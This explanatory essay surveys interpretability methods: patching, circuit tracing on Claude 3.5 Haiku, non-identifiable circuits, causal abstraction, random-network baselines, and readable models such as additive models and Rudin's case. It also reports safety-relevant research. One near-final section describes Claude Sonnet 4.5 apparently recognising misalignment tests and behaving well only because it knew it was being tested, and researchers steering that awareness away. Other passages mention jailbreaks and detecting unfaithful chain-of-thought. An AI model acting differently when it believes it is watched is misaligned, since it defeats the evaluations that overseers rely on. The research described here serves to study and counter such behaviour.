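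The library then classes a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. This rule is crude because a genuine finding would also have a large effect. Grant and colleagues instead train the intervention to keep activations closer to natural ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without losing accuracy, though they present it as only a first step.

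### From single activations to circuits

To explain a whole behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network said to carry it out. They patch or ablate many components, keep those that affect the behaviour, and test whether it remains when they ablate the rest. Path patching is more selective, since it changes only what one component passes to another. In the two-unit network, it would separate the two routes from x₁ to the output.

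*From Approximation to Emergence* regards the evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Patching alone shows only that changing certain components is enough to shift the output, on average, for the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues object that researchers often then call those components *the* mechanism, which also implies that the behaviour needs them and that no other components could produce it.

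### One refusal at three causal levels

Joshi and colleagues match these methods to Pearl's levels, with the example of a language model that refuses some requests.

A probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse shows an association between the two. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode something else, perhaps the topic of the request, that influences both the activations and the refusal.

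Researchers can change how often a model refuses requests by altering its activations, for example by steering, which adds a chosen direction to them. The result is evidence about the effect of intervening at that point on prompts like those tested. It does not show that the model's refusals normally depend on this direction, because the direction may mix several concepts. It also does not show that the intervention would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

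At the counterfactual level, an investigator might ask what change in a model's activations would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. A correct answer for that run may not hold for others.

| Method | What it measures | Level | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well activations predict a property | Association | The model uses the property |
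| Sparse autoencoder | How well a few features rebuild the activations | Association | The features are the model's own concepts |
| Ablation, patching, steering | How the output changes when activations change | Intervention | The behaviour depends on this component alone |
| Circuit discovery | How the behaviour changes when a set of components is ablated | Intervention | This is the only circuit for the behaviour |

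A counterfactual claim about an exact change, such as setting a certain activation to zero, can be checked by rerunning the network with the same random draws, as with the loan model. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for such cases.

The difficulty returns with the questions people actually ask, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous. The investigator has to decide which activations count as recognising danger and what to hold fixed while changing them, and rerunning the model can't settle either choice.

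Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and they admit that such wording may be only a convention. The figure is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

### Circuit tracing with a replacement model

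Patching tests one hypothesis at a time. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, maps many steps of the computation behind one output by analyzing a substitute for the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the ordinary layers of a transformer with a cross-layer transcoder but keep its attention. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses features that are mostly inactive, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations it receives. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).

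The substitute alone only roughly reproduces the original model. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, in a sample that left out the easiest ones. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction to each replaced layer that makes up the difference. They also copy the attention weights and some scaling factors from the original model's run. The corrections guarantee that the output on that prompt is identical, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach it by the same steps.

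With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight. In the two-unit network at (1, 1), for example, h₁ contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the output and h₂ contributes 1 × (−2) = −2. An attribution graph shows such contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. The arithmetic can then be read like that of a linear regression, but it applies to only one prompt, and somebody has to label the features that are its terms.

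A full graph can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Since hundreds of nodes may remain, they group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to "Austin" operates at the same time.

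The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This is persuasive evidence for the intermediate step, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to make the model name California's capital.

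Other tests gave less neat results. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last digit had come from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91.

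### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs across many pairs of features. They ranked the pairs twice, once by how strongly one feature influenced the other in the graph, and once by how much ablating the first feature changed the second in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

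These checks are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, held attention fixed, and picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The procedure also forces the direct effects to agree with the graph up to the layer where an intervention ends. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

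The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into later features but have no explanation of their own. In one representative graph for the smaller model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

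The graph also doesn't explain attention, since it takes the attention weights as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but not that the model attended to it because it came after the earlier "Aunt". Likewise, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer B to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that seem to mark the correct option.

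Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from the successes, and they estimate that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas graph is still good evidence that Haiku can take an intermediate step, but we can infer little from it about how often an investigator would get a useful graph for a prompt that mattered.

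### Circuit tracing in 2026

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that take both images and text, though human experts still work out the final circuit from the graph.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in the image generator FLUX.1. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. In ten of the experiments, annotators compared the original and altered images without knowing which was which.

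In one experiment, researchers tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Under the same limit on changes, changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. This suggests that the graph contains causal information that activations alone do not. But each graph covers only one feature at one place and one step of image generation, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

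Tracing also takes a lot of computation when models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They trace only a few informative tokens in each sentence, then compare the structure of the resulting circuits with a representation of the written sentences. Their score outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. Although the score is built from circuits, it is still evidence of association, because a high score predicts that the benchmark labels the reasoning unfaithful but does not show what produced the answer.

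Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so investigators increasingly need to read that reasoning from the activations.

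Anthropic's Jacobian lens translates the activations at an intermediate layer into concepts, using the average rate at which small changes there affect later parts of the computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. If the lens shows a concept such as "this is a test" just before a model misbehaves, that concept may be the cause, but an investigator still has to suppress it and run the model again to find out.

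## Why incompatible explanations can pass the same tests

Suppressing part of a network shows its contribution only if no other part can perform the same function. Suppose a lender's network has two units, A and B, that each output 1 if the applicant missed a payment last year and 0 otherwise. The network refuses the applicant if either unit outputs 1.

| Units left working | Applicant with a missed payment | Applicant with a clean record |
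|---|---|---|
| A and B | Refuses | Approves |
| A only | Refuses | Approves |
| B only | Refuses | Approves |
| Neither | Approves | Approves |

Suppose a lender's network has two units, A and B, and either is enough to detect missed payments. An engineer who removes only A sees no change, and neither does one who removes only B. Each might report that the missing unit doesn't matter, but if the lender removed both units based on these reports, its network could no longer detect missed payments. This is overdetermination, the presence of several causes, each sufficient by itself for the same outcome.

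*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an equivalent example to show how overdetermination affects circuit discovery. A common way to test a circuit is to ablate everything else and check that the behaviour remains. Unit A alone passes this test, as do unit B alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, but no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them.

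A different experiment can distinguish these explanations. If the engineer sets A to 1 for an applicant with a clean record, the network refuses the application, which it would not do if B were the whole circuit. Setting B to 1 similarly rules out A as the whole circuit, leaving only the explanation that includes both units. But this engineer already knew which units to test. In a large network, the parts that can replace one another may vary with the input, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

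### Parts that compensate

A backup component can stay inactive until the main one fails. Let x be 1 for a missed payment. Component A outputs x, component B outputs max(0, x − A), and the network refuses if A + B is at least 1. While A works, B is always 0, so an engineer can't discover B's backup role from its recorded activations. If the engineer removes A when x is 1, B rises to 1 and the network still refuses. A produced the original refusal, even though the decision would have been the same without it.

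Language models can compensate in a similar way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who ablated components that had seemed important and found that the model's behaviour could stay the same because other pathways made up for the loss. They called this the hydra effect.

An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because a backup component may take over its function. Ablating components in pairs would reveal a single backup, but a network with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, and some components may have more than one backup.

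### Every explanation of a very small network

The two-unit network that compares an applicant's form with the bank statements computes the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained slightly larger networks on the same function in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

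They ran each circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", so that every gate's output followed from the gates before it. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

One unit can be read as two different gates, depending on which of its values we count as "true". In the two-unit network, h₁ is the number of documents that show a second job. It is an "or" if we count every value above 0 as "true", and an "and" if we count only 2. The rest of this network rules out the "and", because that reading treats 0 and 1 as the same, while the network has to flag the application in one case and not in the other. With more units and another layer, many combinations of readings remain possible.

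Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. They searched the network for units whose values matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, then tested each match by intervention. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they had 159 different mappings onto the network.

Two explanations of a network can differ without conflicting. One may describe which inputs the network depends on, while the other describes the steps of its computation. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they describe the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but give different algorithms for it, or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

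Even so, some of the counts look inflated. For another XOR network, the researchers tried 56 formulas and found that four matched. Two of these, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", differ only in whether a unit stands for a statement or for its negation. The other two form a similar pair. But the second pair has an intermediate step that the first lacks, and the formulas fit the network in more than one place, so some of the disagreement is real.

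The number of explanations rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 for networks with two units per hidden layer to a median of 910,000 for those with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

Large models learn many tasks, so they may have less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show that the problem disappears in large models. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

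### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

The intervention tests are based on a theory called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. There must be a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions have matching effects. Changing the system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

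Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They run the network on a base input, but replace the activations that stand for one of the algorithm's variables with those from a source input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm then produce the same output.

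Suppose we think the two-unit network computes whether any document shows a second job (h₁) and whether both do (h₂), and flags the application if "any" is true and "both" is false. Take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and swap "any". In the algorithm, "any" becomes false while "both" stays true, so it doesn't flag the application. In the network, h₁ becomes 0 and h₂ stays at 1, so the output is −2, below the ½ needed for a flag. The algorithm and the network agree here and on the other 15 pairs of inputs, whichever variable we swap.

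A rival algorithm flags the application if "any" and "both" differ. On ordinary inputs it always gives the same answers, because "both" is never true while "any" is false. The swap creates that state, and the rival then flags the application while the network does not, so the rival scores only 15 out of 16. Interventions can thus distinguish two algorithms that agree on all ordinary inputs, although here the evidence against the rival comes from a state that the network never reaches by itself.

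Variables don't always correspond to particular units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Earlier work had found no set of units in it that stood for "the first pair matches". The researchers found the variable only after rotating a layer's activations, that is, measuring them along new axes. The earlier example of adding two activations to recover the feature "legal text" works on the same principle. A fair test therefore has to allow some translation from activations to variables, but it isn't obvious how much.

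### A mapping that fits anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task if any mapping between network and algorithm is allowed. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some mapping makes them agree under every interchange intervention.

The theorem has five conditions:

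- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Because every input produces different activations, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from them and calculate the algorithm's variables. After an intervention, it can set the activations to values that make the remaining layers produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The match then comes from the mapping, and the network might have solved the task in a different way.

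The two-unit network is an exception because it doesn't meet the second condition. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden values, so no mapping could match its hidden layer to an algorithm that stores the form's contents. Language models are less likely to be exceptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets this condition, if we ignore rounding.

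The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a mapping from a limited number of examples, so the researchers tried to find one. They used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

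Only the two largest of the four model sizes tested learn this task. Yet with a non-linear mapping, models of every size reached 100% accuracy under interchange interventions while their weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the problem evidently extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear mappings matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but the difference vanished with non-linear mappings. A researcher who tested only linear mappings might have concluded that the intermediate variables were in the earlier layers.

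The mappings for Pythia had low accuracy when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences, apparently because the mappings had memorised something about particular names. This seems to me the paper's most useful result for anyone running such tests, because a mapping that fails on new names is a poor explanation of how a model handles names, and checking for this takes little effort.

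### Comparisons with random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because nobody had corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases in which a method finds an explanation in a network with random weights. The paper also separates four problems that people often treat as one.

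| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A new sample of prompts gives a different circuit | More data, correction for multiple comparisons |
| Poor fit | The best linear mapping still matches badly | A wider class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | A and B each pass as the whole circuit | Further interventions, or a narrower class of explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe finds a property, and the researcher says the network computes it | Comparison with random networks |

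Some of these remedies conflict. Non-linear mappings improve a poor fit, but they also increase the number of explanations that fit equally well.

The comparison with random networks extends to other methods the idea that researchers had used to test saliency maps. The analyst runs the same method on copies of the network with random weights and counts how many do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

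p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still detect the difference between "awful" and "superb". When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

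Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. The model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did significantly better than that by the end, so the model seems to build some spatial information, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

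This comparison is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It can't be used to choose between A and B in the lender's network, because either unit would detect missed payments much better than a random one.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that circuits in larger models are unstable partly because of a popular method for scoring connections. The method uses Integrated Gradients, so it multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step between the corrupted prompt and the clean one by the change in the activation at that step. Their circuits are about as faithful to the model, and they vary less, or at least no more, when a new batch of similar prompts replaces the old one.

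Rewording the prompts is a harder problem because it can change the circuit that researchers find. Wu and colleagues traced the circuits GPT-2 small uses to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences with different patterns. The circuits fell into two groups, with many shared connections within each group and almost none between them.

Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found many circuits that explained the same behaviour on the same inputs. If a model really uses different circuits for different wordings, then it has no single circuit for the task, and a researcher who averages over all the prompts gets a mixture of them. Because people can word a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They also report a case in which patching a circuit taken from one sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs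 in another sentence.

In tests, circuits for different wordings overlapped more in models trained to have very few non-zero weights. This could mean that such training forces a model to reuse one circuit. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, by a similar amount in one comparison, so the same units may have been serving several purposes.

Some of the apparent instability is harmless. A common score for a circuit's error is

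unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output)|

where the change is from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If the full model's output changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.55, the score is 0.1. If they change by 0.01 and 0.06, the score is 5, though the gap is 0.05 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme scores came from dividing by a very small number in this way.

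Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a stability guarantee that works with any discovery method. They run the method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if the method selects it in more than 95% of runs, with an allowance for sampling error. They leave out any component on which the runs disagree. With 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component would then stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. The limit is one example with their usual settings for images, but can reach 59 with larger datasets.

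For a network that classifies photographs, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the components and were 95% accurate, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. In the circuit for digital watches, the procedure dropped units that responded to hands and wrists.

These accuracy figures can mislead because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the full network's behaviour on those pictures.

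A stable circuit also need not be the only one. If a discovery method always breaks ties alphabetically, it will choose A in the lender's network on every subset, and the procedure will certify A even though B would work equally well.

### Narrowing the choice, or living with it

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved, and some evidence supports this restriction. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear mappings matched the algorithm better as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mappings matched it almost perfectly throughout training. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small networks do encode some variables that way.

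Sutter and colleagues find the linear results suggestive but admit that they can't formally justify preferring them. A researcher who assumes linearity to run the test can't then use the result as evidence for linearity. Assuming linearity also doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the XOR networks, where Méloux and colleagues found thousands of interpretations even though they assigned each gate to a single unit.

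Preferring simple explanations helps, but choosing the sparsest circuit in the XOR networks still did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether a completely different explanation should be dismissed for having one extra node. They see more promise in requiring several kinds of evidence, including a causal reason for leaving out each omitted part. That requirement would work in the lender's network, where someone who proposed A as the whole circuit would have to justify leaving out B and would discover that B can cause a refusal.

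Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. When several explanations still fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily. For the lender, "either unit is enough" is true and more informative than naming A.

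A more radical reply is to judge explanations by what people can do with them instead of asking which one is correct. This is roughly the position behind Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team now picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and uses that task to check whether a method helps. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

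Nanda's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's misalignment tests, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that direction from its activations while it ran. The model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use them again. They didn't need to know whether this direction was the only one involved, or which circuit used it.

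Nanda's team got a clearer result when it applied the same approach to sparse autoencoders. They worked well for generating hypotheses when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, but simpler methods such as linear probes and steering were better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind. The team had learned little about either use from months of improving the autoencoders' reconstruction scores.

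*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if research on a model's internals is judged by its usefulness, it has to compete with methods that ignore the internals and take less work. The research that survives is then the research that scored well, which may not have produced understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison with random networks and an estimate of uncertainty, or it can itself produce false discoveries.

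How much this matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants the lender's network to stop refusing people over missed payments can judge a change by its results, and would soon notice that removing A is not enough. But an auditor who wants to show that the network never uses an applicant's name needs more than a circuit that reproduces the network's decisions without the name, because another circuit in it may use the name.

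## Models built to be readable

The auditor's job is much easier if the lender uses a model whose form shows every use of every input. If a linear regression has no term for an applicant's name, it never uses the name. Decision trees and additive models share this advantage, and they can fit patterns that a linear regression can't.

### Decision trees

A decision tree gives the same output to all cases with the same answers to its yes-or-no questions. The regression for late payments was one day off for each of its four borrowers, but this tree fits them all exactly:

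| Income above €30,000? | Missed a payment? | Predicted days late |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 13 |
| No | Yes | 21 |
| Yes | No | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 |

Software builds a decision tree by trying every way of splitting the cases on one input, keeping the split that reduces the error most, and repeating this within each part.

A tree has two of the four properties that make linear models readable. Its geometry is simple, since the predictions form flat steps over rectangular regions, and the numbers stored in it directly describe its behaviour. But it is not additive, because missed payments add 8 days to the prediction when income is below €30,000 and 12 days when it is above. The same change in an input can also have different effects. A raise from €20,000 to €21,000 does not change the prediction, while a raise that crosses €30,000 cuts it by 6 or 10 days. Räz points out that people therefore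 cannot infer a tree's behaviour elsewhere from its behaviour in one region, so they have to start from the whole set of regions.

The perfect fit is also a reason for caution, because this tree has as many end points as borrowers. Räz notes that a tree can fit any finite dataset perfectly if it grows large enough, and counts only small trees as interpretable. A small tree can be easy to read even when the data contain thousands of inputs, because it uses only the inputs it splits on.

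### Curves instead of coefficients

A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) calls these curves shape functions. One way to fit them is to adjust each curve in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeat until the curves stop changing.

The model stays additive, so people can plot and read each curve separately. An extra €1,000 may matter more at an income of €20,000 than at €90,000, but at any given income it matters equally for every applicant. Because the inputs don't interact, a model with ten inputs that can each take 20 values can be worked out completely with 191 queries, although there are about ten trillion possible combinations of inputs.

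*FlagGAM* (2026) describes several versions of additive models, including explainable boosting machines, which build the curves from many small trees, and neural additive models, which use a separate neural network for each curve. The stored parameters of these models may not mean anything to a reader. But nobody has to read the neural networks' weights, because each network receives only one input and a plot shows everything it does.

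Additivity limits what the model can fit. It can't improve on the regression for the four borrowers, because they have only two different incomes and two different numbers of missed payments, and a curve through two points does no better than a line. It also can't represent the two-unit network that compares an applicant's form with the bank statements. In any additive model,

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

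because both sides add up the same points on the same curves. For that network, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

Many current models therefore add surfaces for selected pairs of inputs, which people can view as contour plots. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that these surfaces are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against knowledge of the subject. Koike restricts each surface to a single lopsided, bell-shaped hill. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

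### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail and medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. One that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so users can't rely on it in any particular case.

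This argument is strong against substitute models meant to copy a whole function, but weaker against methods that answer narrower questions, such as rerunning the model with a higher income to see how one applicant's score changes.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could reproduce the scores fairly well without using the same inputs as COMPAS.

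Complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin reports that a three-rule model is just as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin calls it a myth that making a model readable must reduce its accuracy. When data are structured and the inputs have a natural meaning, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

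Readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains.

### Accuracy on tables of data

A recent comparison of models for heart disease closely fits Rudin's view. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430. Two kinds of boosted trees, which add up many small trees, scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, a neural network scored 0.8432, and a large pretrained model for tables scored 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the pretrained model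 took over 19 minutes.

Readable models do less well on some other datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. Logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, against 0.716 for boosted trees. On another, it scored 0.476, against 0.844 for a single decision tree and 0.942 for boosted trees.

Rudin would object to using such gaps as evidence of a trade-off. The datasets are fixed, so nobody can use what they learn from a readable model to improve the inputs. The comparison also leaves out additive models, and an old tree algorithm is a weak representative of readable models. Better inputs might well close part of the gap, but Lipton pointed out that heavily engineered inputs can make a linear model hard to read.

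*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these comparisons, tested 16 models, including an explainable boosting machine, on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. The best deep networks matched or beat boosted trees, and pretrained models led on small datasets. Individual models generally did best when the researchers combined several tuned versions of them. Averaging additive models that predict a number need not make the result less readable, because the average is also additive. But an average of many trees is much harder to follow than one tree.

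The evidence supports Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, but a lender can't assume this will hold for its own models. It can train both kinds and compare their accuracy, and Rudin accepts using black boxes for this comparison.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In slides about the project's later history, Verma and Gill (2021) report that a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

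A third model, made of readable rules, unexpectedly linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Caruana (2017), who worked on the problem, explains that doctors considered patients with asthma at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers say they did not use the network on patients despite its accuracy.

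Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients die with ordinary hospital care, asthma raises that risk by 6 percentage points, and intensive care lowers it by 10. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, 7% of them die, and the model correctly predicts a low risk. But if a hospital denies them intensive care because of that prediction, 17% will die.

The model correctly predicts deaths under existing treatment but is misleading as a guide to changing that treatment. Caruana (2022) therefore calls such a model good for health insurers but says it must be repaired before doctors use it to choose treatments.

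In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to pneumonia with additive models that include pairs of inputs, and reported that these were as accurate as the best available methods. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, as did chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway. The estimated risk also jumped at round-number ages, and Caruana says such jumps are almost always due to human decisions or policies.

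An additive model is easy to repair because someone can change the asthma term and leave the others alone. But if nearly all asthma patients received extra care, no one can estimate the correct value from the records, and withholding that care to find out would be unethical. So the new value has to come from medical knowledge.

Researchers also needed medical knowledge to recognize that the pattern was misleading, because the model's asthma term would have been the same if asthma really did protect people from pneumonia. They could easily have missed a misleading pattern that looked plausible.

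### When the inputs have no ready meaning

A feature such as "has asthma" has a meaning independent of any model, unlike the brightness of one pixel. An additive model of photographs would have a curve for every pixel, and moving a cat slightly to the left would change the inputs to thousands of those curves. Text has a similar problem because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

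Rudin agrees that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that developers can still build some forms of interpretability into a model without losing accuracy. To do this for images and language, the network has to compute meaningful quantities from the raw inputs, and people have to be able to find them.

### Language models with few connections

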